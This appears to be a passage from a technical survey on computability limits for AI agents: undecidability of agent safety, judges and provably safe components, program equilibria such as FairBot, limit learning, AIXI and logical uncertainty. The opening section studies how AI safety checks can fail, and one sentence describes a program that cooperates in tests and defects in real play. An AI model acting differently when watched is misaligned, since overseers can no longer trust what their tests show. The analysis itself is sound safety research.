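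Rice's theorem is about all programs, but Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that undecidability can remain even when people have to judge only one particular AI system. They study agents made of a language model and a computer on which the model can run programs. One of their agents runs a program p on whatever input it receives and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. For a suitable p, no algorithm can tell for every input whether this agent will run q. If the inputs, the values and the running time are all limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

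A safeguard can control what the computer runs instead of predicting the agent. Rice's theorem prevents it from recognising every program that behaves like q, but it can block any program not on a list of those somebody has proved harmless. Such lists exclude many useful programs, and Franco and Gershenson consider them imperfect. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the proofs have to cover the programs in combination.

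Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, develop the idea of choosing what to run into a general reply. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. But developers can build a model from components they have proved to meet the standard, combining them only in ways that preserve it. For a model that always finishes, they can add a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The pump agent's final instruction is such a judge. If the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, a step counter has to force it to stop so that the judge has an output to check.

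Rice's theorem is no objection to this plan, but the plan needs a judge that is right. Recognising a 0 is easy, while recognising an output that will eventually harm someone is much harder. Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty and treat it as a separate problem. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine built to solve problems like epidemics or poverty could not work under those restrictions. They made this engineering judgement in 2016, and no theorem supports it. AI systems can now write very long machine-checked proofs, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. This makes proofs about software easier to produce but does not determine what the software ought to do.

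Another objection concerns systems that rewrite their own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after the next rewrite. No algorithm can decide this for every system, and the paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. That conclusion is too strong for individual systems. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 on every input, and each day it replaces itself with a program that outputs the next whole number on every input. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof shows that no version ever outputs 0. A self-modifying agent can follow the pump agent's policy and make only changes it has proved safe. As with the pump, it must then forgo some changes that would have been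 safe.

### Programs that read one another

In a program game, unlike in these examples, the other program's behaviour depends on the agent. Each player submits a program, each program receives the text of the other, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. For each program X, what program Y does when it receives the text of X is a fixed mathematical fact, but the player facing Y chooses which of these facts its payoff depends on by choosing which X to submit.

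The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theory predicts that both will defect if they choose their actions directly and play only once.

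In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Players can cooperate in such an equilibrium. CliqueBot, a program that goes back to work by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text by a substitution like the one in Gödel's proof.) Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to another program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two CliqueBots defect if one player adds even a comment to the code.

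It would be better to cooperate with any program that cooperates in return. But no program can decide for every opponent whether it will cooperate, because outputting "cooperate" on a given input is a non-trivial property of the function a program computes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead studies programs that look for a proof about the opponent's behavior and defect if there is none. The simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

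### Löb's theorem and cooperation by proof

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Let S be a system of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that S proves the conditional but not P. Then adding "not P" to S gives a consistent system, S′. Since S′ proves both the conditional and "not P", it proves that S does not prove P. That is equivalent to the consistency of S′, so S′ proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so S must prove P.

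Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can verify the following steps from the two program texts:

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
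3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find a proof and cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if each program stops at a large enough proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study such limited programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and have checked their results in Lean. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it is a FairBot with a length limit. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a large enough limit, two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation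 and defection swapped.

How DupocBot and CupodBot act when they meet was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. The system treats the two acts symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot gets 0. When an agent finds no proof, its payoff can depend entirely on its default action.

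FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot, also by Barasz and colleagues, corrects this weakness by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second proof needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this search fails without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot. However, no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to cooperate with every program except that one.

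### Simulation instead of proof

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice, so a player might prefer a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. If both players use such a program, each program runs the other in an endless loop and neither halts. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends. The program εGroundedFairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that action.

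The random stop makes the program slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average under the payoffs above. If ε is less than one half, this is less than the 2 that cooperation would bring, and a pair of these programs is an equilibrium.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
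|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| εGroundedFairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With three players, the method can fail to halt. A program that runs both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of these does the same. For small ε this is more than one, so the number of simulations may grow forever. Running only one opponent, picked at random, avoids this growth but gives the program too little information to determine whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, it may only have been punishing a simulated defection by player 3.

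Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how deep the simulations go, and each simulated program receives a shorter remainder of it, so they all halt. Programs of this kind can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz showed is possible in a program equilibrium. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve all of these outcomes. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in general whether an opponent's act depends on its private random numbers, so the programs check instead whether the opponent reads those numbers during the run.

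All these results assume that programs halt against one another, and Cooper and colleagues restrict the permitted programs so that no player can gain by deliberately running forever. The results also assume that each program can read the other's full text. Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when it can read less. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays any act the player likes, then equilibria in which players do not randomise have only the outcomes they have in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an opponent on sample inputs has this weakness if the opponent can tell the samples from the real game, because it can then cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

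## What an agent can find out or achieve in the limit: the arithmetical hierarchy, from 1965 onward

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern methods that give one final answer. An agent that may revise its answer can do better on some questions, including the halting problem. How much better it can do depends on the question's logical form, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski began to classify in the 1940s.

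### The levels of the hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks statements about whole numbers by how many alternating "for all" and "there exists" clauses they need before a condition that a program can check. In the names Σₙ and Πₙ, Σ means the first clause is "there exists", Π means it is "for all", and n is the number of clauses.

"M halts" is a Σ1 statement because it means that there exists a step at which M halts. "M never halts" is Π1 because it means that M is still running at every step. "M halts on every input" is Π2 because it means that for every input, there exists a step at which M halts. Its negation, "M runs forever on some input", is Σ2.

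A predicate is Δ2 if it has both a Σ2 form and a Π2 form. One example is "exactly one of the programs M and N halts". Its Σ2 form is that there is a step by which one program has halted, and the other is still running at every later step. Its Π2 form is that for every step there is a later one at which exactly one of the two has halted. The two forms are equivalent because a halted program never restarts.

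The table shows what a general method can do with each predicate. A predicate is confirmable if some program outputs "yes" after a finite time in every case where the predicate is true, and in no case where it is false. It is refutable if its negation is confirmable.

| Goal predicate | Level | Confirmable | Refutable | Decidable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M halts within 1,000 steps | Below Σ1 and Π1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
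| M halts | Σ1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| M never halts | Π1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exactly one of M and N halts | Δ2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| M runs forever on some input | Σ2 | No | No | No | No |
| M halts on every input | Π2 | No | No | No | No |

### Guesses that settle

The last column goes back to two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered programs that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such a program solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, described essentially the same idea. He let a machine change its answer finitely many times, without requiring that anyone can tell when it has finished.

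A simple rule of this kind works for halting. The agent says "M never halts" and runs the program M step by step. If M halts, the agent says "M halts" from then on. Its answer is wrong only while a program that will halt is still running, so the answer is eventually right for every program and changes at most once. But if M never halts, the agent never learns from the rule that its answer is final.

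Putnam proved that a predicate has a guessing rule of this kind exactly when it is Δ2. Suppose first that it has such a rule. Then the predicate is true exactly when, from some stage on, every guess is "yes", which is a Σ2 condition. It is also true exactly when every stage is followed by a later guess of "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

Now suppose the predicate is Δ2. The predicate and its negation both have a Σ2 form, so each is true exactly if some number passes an infinite series of checks. The agent puts the candidates for both sides into one list and keeps checking them. At each stage it finds the earliest candidate that has not yet failed and guesses the side that candidate belongs to. Only the true side has a candidate that never fails, and every candidate listed before the first such one eventually fails, so the guesses settle on the truth.

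These are exactly the predicates that a program could decide with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly. This result, called the limit lemma, goes back to Joseph Shoenfield's work in 1959. Given a guessing rule, a program with the oracle can check whether a search for a later change of guess would ever halt. If it would not, the current guess is final. If it would, the program moves past the change and checks again, which it has to do only finitely often. Conversely, an agent without an oracle can imitate one at stage t by answering "halts" only for programs that halt within t steps. Any computation that finishes uses only finitely many oracle answers, so the imitation eventually gets all of them right.

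Putnam showed that a rule with a fixed maximum number of changes of answer exists for a predicate exactly when the predicate can be built from Σ1 predicates with "and", "or" and "not". For example, two changes are enough for "exactly one of the programs M and N halts". The agent starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one program halts, and switches back if the other halts too.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no general program can tell an agent when a guess is final. If a program could take any converging rule and name a stage after which the rule's guess never changes, the agent could apply the program to the halting rule, wait for that stage and read off whether M halts.

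### Inquiry without a final announcement

Scientists are in much the same position with general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether they are all black. If she uses a bold method, she answers that they are until she sees one of another colour. Like the halting rule, this method eventually settles on the right answer, though, as William James put it, "no bell tolls" when it does. If she uses a sceptical method and asserts only what her observations entail, she makes no false claims, but she never answers the question if all the ravens are black.

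The philosopher Kevin Kelly developed this account of inquiry. His *Uncomputability* (2003) recommends treating uncomputable mathematical problems the same way, as inquiries that converge to the truth without any signal that they have reached it. The two subjects also have closely related theorems. Kelly proved that a method can reliably settle on the correct hypothesis from a list if and only if each hypothesis joins finitely or countably many refutable ones with "or". The refutable hypotheses correspond to the candidates in Putnam's proof, each of which has to pass an endless series of checks.

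A hypothesis can meet this condition without being refutable itself. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations refutes either claim, since any swans of the wrong colour might be the exceptions. But "all but finitely many are white" means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. The ornithologist will eventually settle on the true hypothesis by switching only when more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

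Convergence alone is a weak standard because it allows any finite amount of error. An agent could say "M halts" for the first trillion steps, whatever it observed, and only then start to follow the halting rule, and it would still eventually be right about every program. One reason to prefer the original rule is that it needs at most one change of answer, while the delayed rule may need two. But neither rule gives the agent a credence that M halts, such as 0.7, to use today.

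### Why no rule works for "halts on every input"

No guessing rule can be eventually right, for every program, about whether the program halts on every input. Suppose G were such a rule. Then we could write a program P that, on input n, goes through G's guesses about P from stage n onward and halts at the first "no". (Like CliqueBot, P can refer to its own text.) If G settles on "no", P finds a "no" on every input, so it always halts and G is wrong. If G settles on "yes", P runs forever on every input after the last "no", so G is wrong again.

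The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* places this problem one level above the halting problem. A halting oracle is not enough to decide it. The agent would need an oracle that decides whether programs with access to a halting oracle halt. Computable credences are limited in a related way. Under natural assumptions, they cannot come to accept every true Π1 sentence without coming to reject some true Π2 sentences.

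The agent can still achieve something weaker. It can run M on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, say "yes" each time a run ends, and say "no" at all other stages. If M runs forever on some input, the answers settle on "no". If M halts on every input, the agent says "yes" infinitely often but keeps returning to "no".

Taking more than one limit would solve the problem in theory. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) proved in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* that repeated use of Gold's limit operation reaches every level of the hierarchy. For M, the procedure starts by checking whether M halts within t steps on each of the inputs 0 to n. Letting t grow without bound while n stays fixed, and then letting n grow without bound, gives the correct answer. But an agent could not carry out this procedure, because it would have to complete an infinite wait for one value of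 n before starting on the next.

### The lamp with one switch or many

Suppose the lamp agent can switch the lamp as often as it likes and receives its score of 10 or 0 every day. It can leave the lamp on and turn it off if M halts, which requires no credence about whether M will halt. Either way, the lamp is in the right position from some day onward, so the agent's average daily score approaches 10.

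This changes if earlier days count for more. Suppose each day has 0.9 times the weight of the day before, and M halts at the start of day 31. The lamp was in the wrong position for 30 days, and the remaining days together carry only about 4% of the total weight (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04). An agent with this goal has to consider how likely M is to halt, even though it can correct a mistake later.

If the agent can use the switch only once, it can be sure of ending in the right position for every M only if the lamp starts on. It then waits and turns the lamp off if M halts. If the lamp starts off, the agent would have to confirm that M never halts before turning it on, which it cannot do in general.

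Being right in the limit doesn't help an agent that has to choose the lamp's final position by a deadline, because however long it waits, some programs halt one step later. Unless it has found a proof, it can only rely on its credence, as in the original example.

If the score depends instead on whether M halts on every input, even unlimited switching is not enough. For any switching rule, there is some program for which the lamp settles in the wrong position or never stops changing.

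### Achieving a condition without deciding it

A goal about the agent's own behaviour can be much easier to achieve than matching a fact of the same logical form about a program the agent did not choose. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its charging station forever. This is a Π2 condition, because for every time there must be a later time at which the robot is at the station. As with the requirement to answer every request, no finite record can settle whether the robot meets this condition. But if nothing stops it, the robot can meet it by following a short program that sends it to the station once an hour.

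To do this, the robot only has to produce one history that meets the condition, so it does not decide any Π2 question. A decision method would have to judge every program that might control a robot. For the same reason, the pump agent's suppliers could write provably safe programs even though no method can recognise every safe program.

The robot can even achieve a goal that depends on a Π2 fact no guessing rule can settle. Suppose it should visit the station infinitely often if M halts on every input, and only finitely often otherwise. It can run M on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, one after another, and visit the station each time a run ends. This satisfies the goal for every M, without the robot ever knowing whether M halts on every input. The lamp agent cannot do the same, because its lamp must eventually stay in one position.

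A goal at a low level of the hierarchy is not necessarily achievable either. "Reach the station at least once" is only Σ1, but a locked door can make it impossible.

### Where ideal agents fall in the hierarchy

The choices of an ideal agent can be hard to compute. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that receives an observation and a reward after each action. It considers a very large class of environments, including every one that a program can simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, usually counting later rewards for less.

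AIXI is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate it, give reward 0 as long as the agent acted as AIXI would, and give reward 1 at every step after the agent first did anything else. In this environment, AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy would fall close to 0. But AIXI would still give some fixed weight to this environment, where any deviation is rewarded, so deviating would have the higher expected reward. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

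In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how incomputable AIXI is. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable (Δ2). An ordinary program can then approximate the agent with an "anytime algorithm", one that can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. The credences to which a logical inductor converges are also limit computable.

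AIXI is higher in the arithmetical hierarchy for two reasons, one of which is that actions can tie in value. If two actions differ in value, a close enough approximation will show which is better, but if their values are equal, no approximation can confirm it. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small ε of the best.

The other is that some environments in AIXI's class may stop producing observations, much as a program may run forever without printing anything more. The original definition with an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then no further reward, forever. An agent that knows this and uses the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts all rewards, which corrects the choice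 and also lowers the level in the hierarchy.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| Infinite horizon, counting only histories that never end | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| Infinite horizon, counting all rewards | Δ3 | Δ2 |

Δ3 and Δ4 are defined like Δ2, but with three and four clauses. The levels are upper bounds. For the Δ3 entry in the middle row, Leike and Hutter also show that some choices of the programming language that sets AIXI's weights allow a nearly optimal policy to be used to answer every Π2 question, so that version is not even limit computable. Their alternative gives a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon. They note that ε can shrink over time, so the restriction to nearly optimal policies sacrifices little.

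However, limit computability is only a minimum requirement. An agent has to act at every step, so it has to use its current approximation, as the lamp agent does at its deadline.

Recent work considers environments that contain other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's class contains only environments that a program can approximate from below, and that AIXI itself can't be approximated this way. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the class, so the usual guarantee that AIXI learns to predict its environment no longer applies.

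One solution is to extend the class with a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, and answers at random when a definite answer would make itself false. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours this approach because such an oracle exists and is limit-computable. The resulting agent can treat similar agents as part of its environment, and an anytime algorithm can approximate it. The theory remains far from practice, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

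AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, while the robot's goal concerns its whole infinite history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to utility functions over entire histories, provided they are continuous. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing. A best policy can still exist without continuity. If the robot scores 1 for returning to its station infinitely often and 0 otherwise, its utility is not continuous, but returning every hour is a best policy.

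### Which temporal goals an agent can learn to achieve

The robot also knew how to reach its station, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover by trial and error what its actions do. The agent's goal is usually to maximize a sum of rewards, but researchers also state goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses words such as "always" and "eventually" to express conditions on infinite histories. Examples are "the pole always stays up" and "the car eventually reaches the goal".

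Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can learn with a guarantee after finitely many trials. They call a goal PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent learns a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials needed may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the environment and in the precision and confidence required. The guarantee must hold in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

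Their counterexample uses the goal "eventually reach state h". The agent starts in state g and has two actions. One moves it to h with a small probability p, and the other moves it to a dead end, q, with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. It does not know which action is which. An agent that always takes the action that can lead to h reaches h with probability 1, while an agent that always takes the other action never reaches it.

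Until the agent has seen a move out of g, it can only guess. After N trials, the probability that it has seen none is at least (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and in that case it fails with probability at least one half in one of the two possible environments. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 161 trials if p is 0.01, and more than 16,000 if p is 0.0001. The agent does not know p, so no finite number of trials is enough for every environment. If it can keep returning to g and trying again, it will almost certainly see a move out of g eventually and choose correctly from then on. It can therefore learn the goal in the limit, but it is not guaranteed to have done so by any fixed time.

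Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that after some fixed number of steps, every history has definitely met the goal or failed. "Reach h within 100 steps" is finitary. If p is 0.0001, even the right action has only about a 1% chance of reaching h in that time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that much. For every LTL goal that is not finitary, they construct a pair of environments in which achieving the goal amounts to reaching h. "Never reach q" is not PAC-learnable for the same reason, although a single visit to q refutes it. PAC guarantees are therefore unavailable even for the simplest confirmable and refutable goals with no time limit.

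They also tested existing algorithms on the counterexample, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. As the theorem predicts, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem depends on the agent knowing nothing about p in advance. An algorithm that Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues published in 2014 gives a guarantee if the agent knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Another option is to change the goal so that distant events matter less. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), a follow-up by the three researchers who proved the theorem, covers goals whose value an agent can compute to any desired precision from a long enough beginning of the history. Discounted rewards satisfy this condition if the rewards are bounded. "Eventually reach h" does not, because however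 long the agent has gone without reaching h, it may still get there at the next step.

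## Probabilities for reasoners who have not found the proof, 1967 to 2015

An agent that must act before it can settle a mathematical question needs a credence in the answer. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is odd and nothing if it is even. The digit is far beyond any feasible calculation, and most people would consider 5 a fair price. But standard probability theory permits only credences of 0 and 1 in anything the axioms settle, so it implies that the fair price is either 0 or 10.

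### Savage's problem and the first replies

Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, described this difficulty in 1967. He observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate the digit to obey the theory fully, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox.

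Ian Hacking replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* with a "slightly more realistic" theory. The usual theory requires credence 0 in anything logically impossible. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know q because they have never put the two together. Hacking's theory permits a price of 5 for the ticket until the buyer works out the digit, but it also permits 1 or 9. It removes the requirement of omniscience without explaining which credence is sensible before the calculation.

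The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone. In his chess example, the rules and the position already determine who wins with perfect play, but a player's probability that White will win changes as the analysis goes deeper. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such a change, because its rule for learning is to condition on new information, and conditioning on a theorem that already has probability 1 changes nothing.

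Scientists learn logical facts too. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity implies the observed drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so the new information was that the theory implied it. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed treating "the theory implies the drift" as a sentence about which a scientist can be uncertain. His main requirement is that the conclusion has probability 1 given both the premise and the implication.

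### Gaifman's probabilities on sentences

Haim Gaifman had meanwhile worked out what an ideal reasoner's credences in logical sentences look like. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, give the standard definition. Let T be a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, and let P assign each sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent if it meets two conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
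2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that a sentence is never more probable than anything it implies. Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories, each of which contains T and settles every sentence. P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. All these theories agree on every sentence that T proves or refutes, so a coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences independent of T. For example, it can assign probability 0.9 to the statement that a search for a contradiction in T never halts, but it must already be certain of the correct value of every digit of π.

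Gaifman also studied a condition on general statements. It requires the credence that every natural number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. This is natural for a reasoner who wants to learn general laws from instances. Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended the condition to a more expressive logic in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Some philosophers object to such conditions, arguing that experience is always finite, so the limit never matters in practice. Hutter and colleagues reply that results about limits are usually easier to obtain first and can be sharpened afterwards.

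In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition is far too strong for any real reasoner. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that a coherent P that meets it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Peano arithmetic proves each instance by calculation, so every finite set of instances has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole conjecture. The same step extends to statements with more alternating quantifiers, all the way up the arithmetical hierarchy. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so P lies outside the hierarchy, and no finite number of nested limits can compute it.

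In 2004 Gaifman turned to reasoners with limited resources. He let them assign probabilities over a small, finite collection of sentences and required coherence only for the logical connections they can reach. The collection can grow as they reason. A reasoner can then give a large, untested number a probability of being prime, based on how common primes of that size are, even though arithmetic already determines whether it is prime.

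### The logical priors of the 2010s

Interest revived among researchers who wanted to understand machine reasoning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) included logical uncertainty among the problems that a theory of reliable agents has to solve. One difficulty was deciding where a reasoner's initial credences, called a prior, should come from.

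*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that Abram Demski proposed in 2012, which builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. Every sentence has some chance of being drawn, and shorter sentences are usually more likely. The process draws one sentence after another, keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and rejects the rest. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

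A small lottery shows how this works. Let M be the lamp agent's program, and take three sentences:

- A: M halts within 1,000 steps.
- B: M halts.
- C: If M halts within 1,000 steps, then M halts.

Suppose the lottery gives these and their three negations equal chances, and the only logical connection the reasoner has noticed is that C is a theorem. Drawing C then changes nothing, and the lottery always rejects "not C". If it keeps A, it must also keep B, and if it keeps "not B", it must also keep "not A".

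| Draws that decide the outcome | Resulting theory | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 1/4 |
| not B | not A, not B | 1/4 |
| not A, then B | not A, B | 1/8 |
| not A, then not B | not A, not B | 1/8 |
| B, then A | A, B | 1/8 |
| B, then not A | not A, B | 1/8 |

Adding up the rows gives A a probability of 3/8, B a probability of 5/8 and C a probability of 1. The lamp agent should therefore start with the lamp off, which is worth 6.25, compared with 3.75 for starting with it on.

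Suppose the agent runs M for 1,000 steps and M does not halt. If the agent conditions on "not A", its credence that M halts falls to (1/4) ÷ (5/8) = 2/5, and it should turn the lamp on. If it instead adds "not A" to its axioms and holds the lottery again, B and "not B" are equally likely, so the two switch positions tie.

The full lottery includes every sentence and checks consistency against all the consequences of the axioms. Since the axioms settle whether M halts within 1,000 steps, A would have probability 0 or 1 from the start. Such sentences get probabilities between 0 and 1 only in approximations, where the reasoner has found some of the contradictions but not others. As the reasoner searches longer proofs, these approximations approach Demski's prior.

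The prior has odd consequences even for a reasoner with unlimited time. If an axiom states that exactly 90 of 100 otherwise logically unrelated sentences are true, then with no other information each should have probability 0.9. But in the lottery, the first of these sentences to be drawn are about as likely to be set false as true. After about 20 of them have been drawn, 10 are typically false, so the other 80 must be true. Short sentences tend to be drawn early, so they have probabilities near one half, while long ones have probabilities near 1.

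Paul Christiano's 2014 report on "non-omniscience" started from the reasoner's limits instead. He relaxed the consistency requirement to constraints that a bounded reasoner could check, and looked for a tractable way to assign and update probabilities under them. His framework also treats physical observations, such as the number on a calculator's display, as evidence about mathematics.

### Why no program can compute coherent credences

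Approximation is unavoidable, because no computable P is coherent over arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove this by using such a P to construct a computable, complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. A program goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accepts either each sentence or its negation, keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above 0. It can always do this because the current probability is divided between the two options, so at least one has a positive share. The program calculates both shares more and more precisely until one is clearly positive, then accepts that option.

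The accepted sentences are consistent, since a contradiction would have probability 0, and they include every theorem, since the negation of a theorem also has probability 0. For every sentence, they include either the sentence or its negation. The program would therefore list a complete, consistent set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem rules out.

Some credences are both coherent and computable in the limit. With a halting oracle, an agent can go through the sentences and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. The resulting P takes only the values 0 and 1, but a weighted average of several such assignments can take values in between. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can approximate all of these values in the limit.

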